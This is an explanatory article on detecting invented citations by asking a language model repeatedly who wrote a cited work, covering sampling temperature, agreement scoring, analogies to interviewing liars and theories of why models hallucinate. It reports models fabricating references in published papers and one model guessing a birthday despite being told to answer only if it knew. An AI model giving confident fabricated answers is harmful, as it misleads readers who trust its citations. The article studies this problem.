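# Detecting invented references by asking a language model who wrote them

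## Invented references and two ways to question a model about them

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite works that do not exist. Researchers also call these invented references hallucinated or fabricated. The obvious way to catch one is to look it up. Without a database, someone can ask the same model several times who wrote the cited work, starting a new conversation each time, and check whether the answers agree.

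An example from marketing shows the problem a reader faces. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The output listed an article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", dated 2010, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

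The article does not exist, though many of its parts do. The names Chitturi and Raghunathan come from a real study, another real paper has a title that begins "RFM and CLV", and the journal is real. The rest of the title and the numbers match nothing real. A specialist would recognise some of the names, and anyone else would see a complete entry in the right format. The date might make a careful reader suspicious, since Niimi had asked for recent work. Otherwise, readers would have to search for the article to find out that the combination is false.

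Entries like this now appear in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large archives: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched scholarly indexes for each title and counted those they could not find. Some titles were already impossible to find long before ChatGPT, because of garbled entries or obscure sources, so the team used the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. They estimate that the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025, a projection from data that stop in August. The estimate cannot be used to identify individual invented references, and it is probably low, since a real title with the wrong authors would pass the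 check.

Computational linguistics has the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three of the field's main conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and confirmed by hand that 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, contained at least one invented reference. In 2026 the program chairs of ACL rejected more than 100 already accepted papers after human experts confirmed that they cited works that did not exist. In biomedicine, Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and in one in 277 by early 2026. None of these counts proves that a model wrote any given entry. Sakai and his co-authors point out that authors also copy bad entries from Google Scholar and reference managers, and according to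 the *Lancet* audit, paper mills and deliberate manipulation are other possible causes.

### How a model writes a citation from memory

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. When the model is used, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model without a search tool has no bibliography to consult, so it produces the authors, title and page numbers of a citation in the same way as any other text.

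This works well for a famous paper, because its authors and title have appeared together in so many reference lists, blogs and lecture notes that after the first few words the correct continuation has nearly all the probability. For an obscure or nonexistent paper, the probability spreads over many continuations that would each look right, and fragments of different real works can end up in one entry. Niimi explains the marketing example this way, and his larger test supports the explanation. He had GPT-4.1 produce 100 records on twenty topics in computer science and checked each by hand. Records of papers with more than about 1,200 citations were mostly close to word for word, while records of less cited papers had more errors.

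The software can either pick the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much the results vary. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the chance of picking that token is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose three surnames could come next, with chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As the temperature falls towards 0, the leading surname's chance approaches 100 per cent, so a temperature of 0 means always picking the most probable token.

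Asking a model the same question several times at temperature 0 would reveal almost nothing, because the same top choice would come back each time. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a temperature of 1 in its main experiment on the method when collecting several answers, and 0 when collecting only one.

The repeats also have to come from separate sessions, because a model predicts each token from the text already in the session, including its own earlier answers. If it has just named three authors for a paper and the user asks again in the same session, it will most likely give the same three names, whether or not the paper exists. A separate session starts with none of the earlier answers, so any agreement between sessions has to come from what the model learned in training or from cues in the question.

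### Wholly invented, hybrid and grounded references

Some false citations refer to real papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One cites a nonexistent article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another cites "MuSR", a real paper on testing the reasoning of language models, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who was not among them, and replaces its 2024 conference with a different one from 2023. A hybrid reference is a citation like this one, which combines a real title with the wrong authors, venue, year or identifier.

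Estimates of how common hybrids are depend a good deal on the method. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 citations as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false parts (a broader class than hybrids, since it includes real authors with a false title). In Niimi's test, 15 records were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, and 17 matched no paper at all. The difference in method partly explains the gap. GPTZero's tool flags citations that it cannot verify, which probably favours those with no real counterpart, whereas Niimi counted a record as wrong even if the only error was in its page range.

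Reported rates of invention have the same ambiguity. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for references and reported that 11.4% to 56.8% of their citations were hallucinated, depending on the model. He counted a citation as real only if its title, authors and year together came close enough to a database record. With a somewhat looser threshold, the range fell to 9.3% to 23.8%. A model with web search then checked 75 of the borderline citations and judged 71 to be genuine works. Much of the higher rates therefore comes from real papers cited with faulty details, so readers need to know which of the two errors is included in a "hallucination rate".

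Suppose someone takes the title from the faulty MuSR entry and asks a model who wrote it, repeating the question in separate sessions. If the model has learned the paper well, it will name the right authors every time. That agreement is good evidence that the title is real, but no evidence that the entry is correct. To catch the error, the user would have to compare the model's answer with the names in the citation.

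Agrawal and his co-authors define a hallucination as fabricated text with little or no basis in the training data, so a statement can be false without being a hallucination. Their example is the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that repeats it is wrong but not hallucinating, because plenty of people have written it down. A model could also hallucinate a title that happens to belong to a real paper missing from its training data, although Agrawal and his colleagues found this to be quite rare.

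A grounded reference is one whose title has a basis in the training data. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, so the experimenters instead searched the web for the exact title and treated the reference as grounded if anything came up. This is reasonable for academic titles, because publishers want readers to find their articles and most titles are too specific to appear on the web by chance.

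The stand-in worked better in 2023 than it does now. One of the citations in Ansari's collection, a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of someone else's paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks a model probably picked up the false entry in training and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors might equally have copied it themselves, or two models might have invented the same reference. If he is right, the citation was both grounded and false. Zhao and colleagues find a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar, which lists works that nobody can trace because other papers cite them. Searches will therefore increasingly return invented titles as well as real ones.

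### The direct and the indirect question

Agrawal and colleagues chose to study invented references because they are a convenient case of language models making things up. Models invent references often. A paper's title doesn't change after publication and usually appears in several public places, so the training data probably contained it. Most importantly, a program can tell real references from invented ones. On a sample of 100 titles, the automatic web search agreed with each of four human experts at least 99 times. Free-form factual claims are much harder to study, because people can phrase them in many ways and nobody outside the developer can tell whether the training data contained them.

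Some titles are still hard to classify as real or invented, such as one that adds a subtitle to the name of a real book. References are a good test case because they are easy to look up, but that also makes the method least necessary for them. The experimenters concede that a curated index would catch more invented references. They hoped the technique might also work where answers are harder to check.

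They compared two ways of questioning the model. A direct question is a yes-or-no question about whether the work exists. An indirect question assumes that it exists and asks for a detail, usually the authors. In their example, the model says yes when asked whether there is a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked who wrote it, the model names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The two lists share no names, which is a reason to doubt that the paper exists.

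The idea comes from police interviews. Handbooks advise detectives to question witnesses separately and to ask open questions, because two people who did not see the same thing can easily both say yes to "was he holding a gun?" but will struggle to give matching descriptions of what he held. The parallel is imperfect because separate sessions with one model are more like repeated interviews with a single witness who forgets each interview as soon as it ends, and who can make the same mistake every time.

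Agrawal and colleagues expected that, when asked about an invented work in several sessions, a model would seldom name the same authors each time but would more often assert each time that the work exists. Naser has since found a related pattern in whole citations. Citations that a model produced in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for citations that appeared in at least two runs. He did not ask follow-up questions about authors, so this supports the hypothesis only indirectly, but it fits the idea that models give more consistent output about real works than about invented ones.

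Even if the hypothesis holds, a detector also needs the model to give matching answers about real works. A title may well have appeared in a model's training data often enough for the model to reproduce it without having learned who wrote it. Its answers would then vary as they do for an invented work, and the user would throw out a good reference. How much this weakens the detector depends on the model, which may partly explain why the indirect question did better than the direct one on some of the models in the experiment but only about as well on GPT-4, the strongest of them.

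## How the questions are asked and scored

To compare the two kinds of question, Agrawal and colleagues converted a model's answers about the title of each cited work into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the reference is more likely to be grounded.

The experimenters asked each model to list the titles of five existing references on a topic in computer science, then questioned it about each one. They questioned each model only about its own titles, so GPT-4 was never asked about ChatGPT's, whereas Naser also looked for citations on which several models agreed. Someone could also use the procedure on a title the model didn't generate, such as one from a student's bibliography.

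The questions contain only the title. Authors' names are more ambiguous because some reference lists spell them out and others abbreviate them. If the question included the cited authors, the model could also copy them into every answer, which would make the agreement meaningless. The score therefore covers only the title, so a hybrid reference can score 1.

### Asking whether the work exists

Agrawal and colleagues asked the direct question in three ways. The plain version reads: 'Does the reference "Principles of Artificial Intelligence: Planning" exist? Output just yes/no.' Some models strongly favor one answer when a question has no context, and may treat any title they are asked about as real. The researchers therefore wrote two more versions that reveal where the title came from.

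In the conversation version, the experimenters put the title into a short made-up exchange in which a user asks for a famous reference, the assistant gives the title, and the user asks whether it exists. In the list version, they tell the model that a language model generated some references, show it all five titles from the original list, and ask whether a particular one exists.

The paper illustrates all the versions with the same title. The model's answer is no in the conversation version and yes in the list version. Each is a single answer, so the difference could be due to the wording or to chance.

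To calculate the scores, the experimenters collected ten answers to each version at temperature 1, in separate sessions, and took the share that contained the word "yes". Any other reply, including an empty one, counted as a no. For the communication complexity survey, eight of the ten answers to the direct question were yes, giving a score of 0.8.

The direct questions are partly based on work at the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. They then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. They could directly read the probability that the model assigned to "(A)". ChatGPT's interface did not provide such probabilities, so Agrawal and colleagues estimated them by asking repeatedly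 and counting the answers.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, about one in six sets of ten answers will contain eight or more yeses. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the work has an 80 per cent chance of existing. Kadavath and colleagues found that when they gave the model no worked examples in the prompt, its probabilities of "true" were a poor guide to how often its answers were right, and were typically close to 50 per cent. They also tested a model further trained on human feedback, as chatbots are, and its probabilities were badly off until they raised the temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probability more evenly. A chatbot at temperature 1 might therefore give ten identical answers about a title even when it has little information about it. Agrawal and colleagues don't assume that their scores are true probabilities,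 and use them only to rank titles and to separate high scores from low ones.

The list version follows another of the Anthropic team's results. On tasks with short answers, their model judged an answer more accurately if it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. Their example asks who the third president was, and the five attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether Monroe is correct. Only one of these names can be right, and Jefferson appears twice, which is a useful hint. A list of five titles helps much less, because all five works could exist, or none, and a title will rarely appear twice. At most, a famous textbook in the list might make a vaguer title beside it look doubtful.

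### Asking who wrote it

The indirect question needs an extra step, since a program can count yeses but can't count lists of names. For each title, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask the model who wrote the work, in three separate sessions at temperature 1, and keep the first 100 characters of each answer.
2. Show the model two of the answers at a time and ask it to rate the overlap between the names from 0 to 100. Three answers make three pairs.
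3. Divide each rating by 100 and average the three results.

If *o*₁₂ is the rating for answers 1 and 2 after the division, and likewise for the other pairs, then

agreement score = (*o*₁₂ + *o*₁₃ + *o*₂₃) / 3.

The experimenters ask for the authors' first names and surnames, separated by commas, and tell the model not to mention the reference in its answer. Answers are cut off at a hundred characters, which is enough for about five or six full names, so a longer list loses the names at the end. This matters little if the model always gives the names in the same order, but if the order changes between sessions, the cut can remove different people from two lists that originally named the same people.

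Sometimes the model gives no names and begins its answer with something like "I could not find a specific reference titled". The experimenters instruct the model to rate the overlap as 0 if either answer is not a list of authors. Without this instruction, three refusals in nearly the same words could count as perfect agreement, and the title would score 1. The experimenters' program also records a 0 if the rating contains no number.

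Each answer belongs to two of the three pairs, so one refusal sets two ratings to 0 and limits the score to at most 1/3, even if the other two answers match exactly. Two refusals make the score 0. If a model often declines to name authors, real works will therefore get low scores as well as invented ones.

Agrawal and his co-authors first tried comparing the two lists of names by string matching, in which a program compares the characters directly. They found it inaccurate, and it required someone to choose settings. The program needs a rule for deciding whether "José García" and "J. Garcia" are the same person, and a rule loose enough to match them may also match two different people called Garcia. The researchers found that a language model could compare the names accurately, so they used one instead and told it to ignore small differences such as accents and middle initials. They warn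 that it may do worse on names from groups in which names vary less.

### One title from start to finish

The two author lists quoted earlier for "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" came from a set of three:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff

The paper reports that the model rated the Braverman and Gelles lists 0, with the explanation that they have no names in common. The Rao list shares no names with either of them, so the other two pairs should also get 0. The agreement score is (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0. The direct question gave 0.8 for the same title.

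All nine people are real researchers, and each list is a real team. *Trading information complexity for error* (2016) cites "From information to exact communication", a 2013 conference paper by Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein. Gelles, Moitra and Sahai studied how two parties can communicate reliably over a noisy channel in *Efficient and explicit coding for interactive communication*. Anyone who saw only one of the answers would have seen a plausible set of authors from the right field.

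Of the names given, Rao and Yehudayoff are the closest match for the title. They wrote *Communication Complexity and Applications* (2020), which has the same title without "A Survey". In the preface they call it a textbook of basic concepts and "not a survey of the latest research results". One session named them, and if all three had, the agreement score would have been 1.

Partial matches are usually harder to rate than answers that match completely or not at all. For example, suppose the session that named Gelles, Moitra and Sahai had instead named Braverman, Rao, Weinstein and Yehudayoff, who have also published together, on a related problem. This new list would share two names with the Braverman list and two with the Rao list, but those two lists have no names in common.

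The experimenters ask "how much overlap is there in the author names" but don't define overlap. The model could reasonably divide the number of shared names by the length of the longer list, the length of the shorter list, or the number of different people across both lists.

| Pair | Shared names | Out of the longer list | Out of the shorter list | Out of all the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman list and new list | Braverman, Weinstein | 50 | 50 | 33 |
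| New list and Rao list | Rao, Yehudayoff | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Braverman list and Rao list | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement score** | | **0.33** | **0.50** | **0.28** |

The same three answers can therefore score anything from 0.28 to 0.50, depending on how the model interprets the question, and it may not use the same method for every pair.

The problem disappears if every pair of lists either matches fully or shares no names, but then only three scores are possible. The score is the fraction of the three pairs that match, so it is 0 if all the answers differ, 1/3 if two are the same, and 1 if all three are the same. It can't be 2/3, because if answer 1 matches answer 2 and answer 2 matches answer 3, then answers 1 and 3 must match too. This makes the score stricter than a majority vote, since a title gets only 1/3 even when two of the three sessions name exactly the same authors.

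Real scores mostly follow this pattern. An early version of the paper lists agreement scores for 120 titles, 60 from ChatGPT and 60 from GPT-4. A web search had found half of each model's titles. Of the 120 scores, 59 are 0, seven are 0.33, 32 are 1, and the other 22 have values such as 0.17, 0.5 or 0.78. Three titles scored 0.67, so the model must have rated at least one pair for each as a partial match.

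### From a score to a verdict

Agrawal and colleagues also combined the two kinds of question. They averaged the scores from the three versions of the direct question, and then took the mean of that average and the agreement score:

combined score = ½ × agreement score + ½ × (plain + conversation + list) / 3.

The indirect question counts for half of the result, and each version of the direct question counts for a sixth. The experimenters chose equal weights for the two kinds of question and did not tune them on titles they already knew to be real or invented.

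The communication complexity title, for example, had an agreement score of 0 and scored 0.8 on the plain question. The paper gives no scores for the other versions, but if they were 0.5 and 0.2, the direct average would be 0.5 and the combined score would be (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. The eight yeses on the plain question would still raise the combined score, but it would be far below the 0.8 they give alone.

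Combining the scores also helps break ties. About half of the 120 listed titles had an agreement score of exactly 0, so the indirect question can't rank them against each other. The direct answers can still put some of these titles above others. If a model answers yes for every title, the direct half adds 0.5 to every score and the ranking doesn't change.

The user has to choose a threshold score for keeping a reference. Titles that score at or above it count as grounded, and those below it count as invented. No single threshold suits every model. For example, every combined score is at least 0.5 for the model whose output is always yes, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept every title.

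Going by the listed agreement scores for GPT-4, a threshold of 0.9 would pass 19 of the 30 titles that the search had found and one of the 30 that it had not. A threshold of 0.3 would pass 25 of the found titles and three of the others, and accepting any score above 0 would pass 28 and four. The samples are too small to show which threshold is best, but a lower one clearly accepts more real references and more invented ones.

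Agrawal and colleagues measured how each set of scores performed across the whole range of thresholds rather than choosing one. They think accepting an invented reference is arguably worse than rejecting a real one, which would favour a high threshold. Someone who plans to look up every surviving reference anyway could use a lower one.

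## Why disagreement between answers points to an invented work

The agreement score can separate real works from invented ones only if answers about real works match more often. A short calculation shows when we should expect this, and why agreement is weaker evidence when the only possible answers are yes and no.

### How often two answers match

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote a certain work, and the model gives author list 1 with probability *p*₁, list 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on. The chance that two separate sessions both give list *k* is *p*ₖ × *p*ₖ. Adding this up over all the lists gives the chance that the two answers match:

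*M* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

If the model remembers the work well, one author list might have a probability of 0.9. Its square is 0.81, and the squares for the other lists add at most 0.01 because their probabilities total only 0.1, so *M* is between 0.81 and 0.82. For an invented work, suppose that twenty lists are equally likely, at 0.05 each. Then *M* = 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. Two answers therefore match about four times in five for the remembered work and one time in twenty for the invented one.

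The procedure collects three answers instead of two, which widens the gap. The table shows how often each agreement score would occur, assuming that any two lists either match completely or share no names, and that the less likely lists for the remembered work never match each other.

| Agreement score | Remembered work | Invented work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all three match) | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| 1/3 (two match) | 24.3% | 14.25% |
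| 0 (none match) | 2.8% | 85.5% |

A score of 1 is almost 300 times as likely for the remembered work as for the invented one, and a score of 0 is about 30 times as likely for the invented work. A score of 1/3 is only weak evidence that the work is real.

If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability *q*, two of its answers match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never less than one half. At *q* = 0.9 the probability is 0.82, about the same as for two author lists when the model remembers the work well. But a model can reach 0.9 without any information about the title, by tending to say yes whenever it is asked whether something exists. That general tendency can't produce matching author lists, because the model would have to give the same names for the same title each time.

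Counting the yeses, as Agrawal and colleagues did, doesn't remove the model's tendency to say yes, but asking directly whether a work exists can still be useful if that tendency is weaker for invented works. If the model had a 95 per cent chance of saying yes to a real title and a 50 per cent chance for an invented one, ten answers would usually be enough to tell them apart.

Answers scatter in the same way when a model guesses a birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. If its guesses were spread evenly over the year, two of them would match only one time in 365.

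Kalai has a real birthday, so the disagreement between answers shows only that the model had not learned the date. To conclude from such disagreement that a work does not exist, the user has to assume that the model would have learned who wrote it if it were real.

### What the calculation assumes

If the model has only partly learned a real work's authors, its answers agree much less often. Suppose the correct list has a probability of 0.5 and the remaining probability is spread over many other lists. *M* is then about 0.25, all three answers match only one time in eight, and half the time no two answers match. A user with a high threshold would reject most such works.

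The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it also assumes that the sessions are independent. Separate sessions normally are, unless the chatbot carries notes from one conversation to the next. All the sessions use the same model, so asking more often improves the estimate of *M* but doesn't add a second source on who wrote the work.

Finally, the model must not favour one author list for an invented title. *M* squares each probability, so one likely list raises it much more than many unlikely ones. If one wrong list has a probability of 0.7, *M* is at least 0.49, however the remaining probability is distributed. Because *M* does not depend on which list is correct, a wrong list raises it as much as an equally probable correct one.

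This last assumption sometimes fails. A web search had not found 60 of the titles in the early listing by Agrawal and colleagues, and two of those 60 had an agreement score of 1. With twenty equally likely lists, the expected number would be 0.15. The sample is small, but some invented titles evidently suggest particular authors.

Other methods of this type have similar weaknesses. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that consistency checks depend heavily on the variety of prompts and on how the user samples the answers. They also find that confidence-based methods often miss errors that a model makes confidently.

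### What happens when interviewers separate liars

Research gives mixed support for the common-sense advice to question witnesses separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2014 review of experiments on consistency and lying. The reviewers found little basis for the common belief that truthful suspects are always more consistent than liars. In ordinary interviews, adult liars were usually at least as consistent as people telling the truth.

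The usual explanation is that liars prepare a story and repeat it, whereas truthful people reconstruct events from memory and get some details wrong. In one experiment in the review, six pairs of people went to a zoo and six other pairs made up a visit. When interviewers questioned everyone separately, the pairs who had made up their visit gave more consistent accounts.

Interviewers can try to get around this by asking about something the liars haven't prepared. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested the idea on pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together. Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, describe the set-up, which used 80 students. Twenty pairs really had lunch at a restaurant. The other twenty took two £5 notes from a purse, and the experimenters told them to use the lunch as an alibi.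 All the pairs could prepare before an interviewer questioned each student alone. The experimenters promised £10 to anyone the interviewer believed.

Of the 40 liars, 26 said they had agreed on a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth tellers. Eight of those 26 had discussed what they would claim to have eaten and drunk, but only three had discussed the restaurant's location and where they sat.

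The interviewer first asked questions that the liars were likely to expect, such as what they did in the restaurant. Later questions covered details such as where the closest other diners were sitting, and the interviewer also asked for a sketch of the room. In a later article with the same main title, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report that comparing partners' answers to the expected questions identified the liars no better than chance. Comparing their answers to the unexpected questions classified up to 80 per cent of pairs correctly. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of research on groups of suspects, gives the range as 60 to 80 per cent.

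Unexpected questions seem less useful when there is nothing to compare the answers with. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), ten interviewers questioned 120 people one at a time about a task on a university campus. Half had done the task and half were pretending they had. The interviewers judged on the spot who was lying, and the unexpected questions did not raise their accuracy above chance. The questions did help people who later read the transcripts.

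A more recent preprint, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, combines results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports how much truth tellers and liars differed in consistency, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. For consistency between several statements by the same person, the difference was 0.05, which is practically nothing. For consistency between members of a group, it was 0.39, but the results varied too much to show whether the difference was real. For consistency between a person's statement and outside evidence, it was 1.38.

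Repeated sessions with one model most resemble several statements from one person, the case where consistency was no help at all. This is only a weak objection to the indirect question, because the reason consistency failed there mostly doesn't apply to models. A person who lies twice remembers the first lie and tries not to contradict it. A model in a separate session can't remember its earlier answer and isn't trying to protect a story.

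Experimenters have tried to put human liars in a similar position. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, they interviewed people a second time without warning, asked about minor details and left them little time to think. Under those conditions, the liars were less consistent than the truth tellers.

The results with people, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence about how well the indirect question works. A model can also give matching answers without collusion, for example when a title strongly suggests a well-known author. Only tests on models can show how often this happens.

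### In what sense a model "knows"

The author lists a model gives tend to vary for invented references and are often accurate for real ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore write that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating, though they put the word in quotation marks and mean it in a fairly limited sense.

The information is in the model in the sense that someone can extract it by asking several times and comparing the answers. The scatter in the answers reflects the model's probabilities, much as many tosses of a coin reveal its bias. But the model may not use this information while it is writing a citation. The birthday example suggests that models sometimes don't. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to answer only if it knew the date, yet it answered all three times, and comparing the answers would have shown that they were guesses.

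Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoid the word "know". A model may fail to answer a question but pick the right answer from a list, or answer correctly when the wording changes, so whether it "knows" a fact depends on which reasonable test is used. Similarly, a title might pass the direct question and fail the indirect one, and there is no obvious reason to treat either result as the model's real opinion.

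### Is the fault in training or in generation?

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, it must already contain enough information to produce fewer of them. The problem may then lie in generation, the process that turns the model's probabilities into text, rather than in training or in what the model has stored. At the end of the paper, they say more cautiously that hallucination is "not entirely a problem of training".

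A developer could have software question the model about each title and delete those with low scores before the user sees them. This would need no new training, although the experimenters call their procedure impractically expensive. But a filter removes bad output whatever its cause, so its success would not show that the fault began in generation.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem back to training. Adam Kalai is an author of both papers, and the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The later one compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and the other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. The model's own probabilities decide the verdicts. If there are |*E*| possible errors, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai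 and his co-authors prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. It is much smaller than |*E*| for birthdays, for example, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements that pass and how often such statements occur in the training text. Training a model to predict text tends to keep this difference small.

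The factor of 2 arises because half of the test consists of true statements and half of errors. If a tenth of all possible errors wrongly pass, they make up at least a tenth of the model's output, because each has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If true statements making up a tenth of the training text also wrongly fail, a calibrated model must produce failing statements about a tenth of the time. Each failing statement has a very low probability and few are true, so nearly all of that output consists of errors. The judging error is 10 per cent, since a tenth of each half of the test is judged wrongly, but the generation error is at least about 20 per cent.

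The inequality implies that a model that judges badly must produce many errors, but a model that judges well may also produce many, for instance if a few wrong statements come up very often. The theorem is therefore consistent with Agrawal and colleagues' finding that a model can invent many references and still help to detect them. The theorem also doesn't predict how well a detector will do, because it concerns errors picked at random, whereas the detector has to judge the model's own inventions, which were likely enough for the model to produce them.

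Kalai and colleagues give a more specific estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had made a narrower version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), showing that models that predict text well should hallucinate even if the training data contain no factual errors. The birthday estimate applies less clearly to published papers, because a title usually appears in many places. It gives a reason to expect mistakes about rarely cited papers, but not about famous ones.

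A finished chatbot could still decline to answer instead of inventing a reference. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots seldom decline because developers' tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated confidence level and deducting points for mistakes. At a 90 per cent level, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one, so the same guess would lose 8.5 points on average. If they are right about the incentive, the later stages of training are partly at fault, and filtering the output would not correct them.

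Evidence also points to a fault at the moment of answering. Ruscio and Thompson looked inside eight small open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, as they answered short factual questions. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and only the last one determines the next token. The researchers checked whether they could decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers, and required it to score higher there than the answers to similar questions. In a substantial share of the failures, the correct token passed this test, but the model's final scores favoured a different token.

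They then raised the final signal for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this made the correct first token the top choice in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because a correct first token does not guarantee a correct answer. For a reference, a model might get the first author's name right and still make up the co-authors.

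These results fit the view that some errors arise during generation, at least in small models and for facts that have left some trace in the model. They could help explain why a model names the wrong authors for a real paper. They are much less relevant to an invented paper, because it has no correct authors for the model to decode.

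## What the comparison of direct and indirect questions found

Agrawal and colleagues compared direct and indirect questions on 6,000 titles, 1,000 from each of six language models. The indirect question clearly did better on ChatGPT and GPT-3. On GPT-4, it did about as well as asking directly whether the work exists. Neither kind of question worked well on the other three models, all versions of Llama 2.

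### The titles and their labels

The topics came from the Association for Computing Machinery's classification system, which divides computer science into 12 broad subjects and 543 specific topics. The experimenters drew 200 of the specific topics at random and asked each model for the titles of five existing references on each. If a model failed to produce a full list, they ran the request again.

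Three of the models, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-35-turbo) and GPT-4, came from OpenAI. The others were the chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first version of the paper, from 2023, covered only the OpenAI models, while the version published in March 2024 includes the Llama results.

Agrawal and colleagues searched the web with Bing to sort the titles into grounded and invented. They had also tried academic indexes such as Semantic Scholar, but these lacked many real works.

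The four experts who checked a sample of Bing's labels were computer scientists, and they agreed beforehand on how to treat near misses. They counted "Theory of Computation: Design and Practise" as invented, because only "Theory of Computation" exists, but they counted a title that only drops the word "an" as grounded. Each expert then disagreed with Bing on at most one title in 100. Corrected for chance, each expert's agreement with Bing was at least 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

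The experts also relied on a search engine, since each title came with a Google link restricted to pages dated September 2021 or earlier. Their agreement with Bing therefore shows that Bing did as well as a careful person searching the web, but not that either would find every real work. The experts saw only titles generated by GPT-4.

The experimenters also checked the 120 titles with published agreement scores by hand and found the vast majority of Bing's labels correct, though a few are doubtful. Bing labeled ChatGPT's "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" as found, but the match was a news headline with different wording. It labeled GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as invented, although the hand search turned up a work with exactly that title.

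By Bing's labels, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, the lowest share of the six models, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 invented 76.7%, the highest. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mistakenly attributes the highest figure to the 7-billion-parameter model.

These shares are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models still invent references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and judged each citation by its title. Depending on the model, between 14.23% and 94.93% of the citations were invented. The share also depends on the request. For all ten models that Naser tested, it was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when he asked for "recent and influential" references than when he asked for "seminal and foundational"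 ones. The request in the 2023 experiment was only for "existing" references, so its shares might not hold for a different request, even with the same models.

### How to read an AUC

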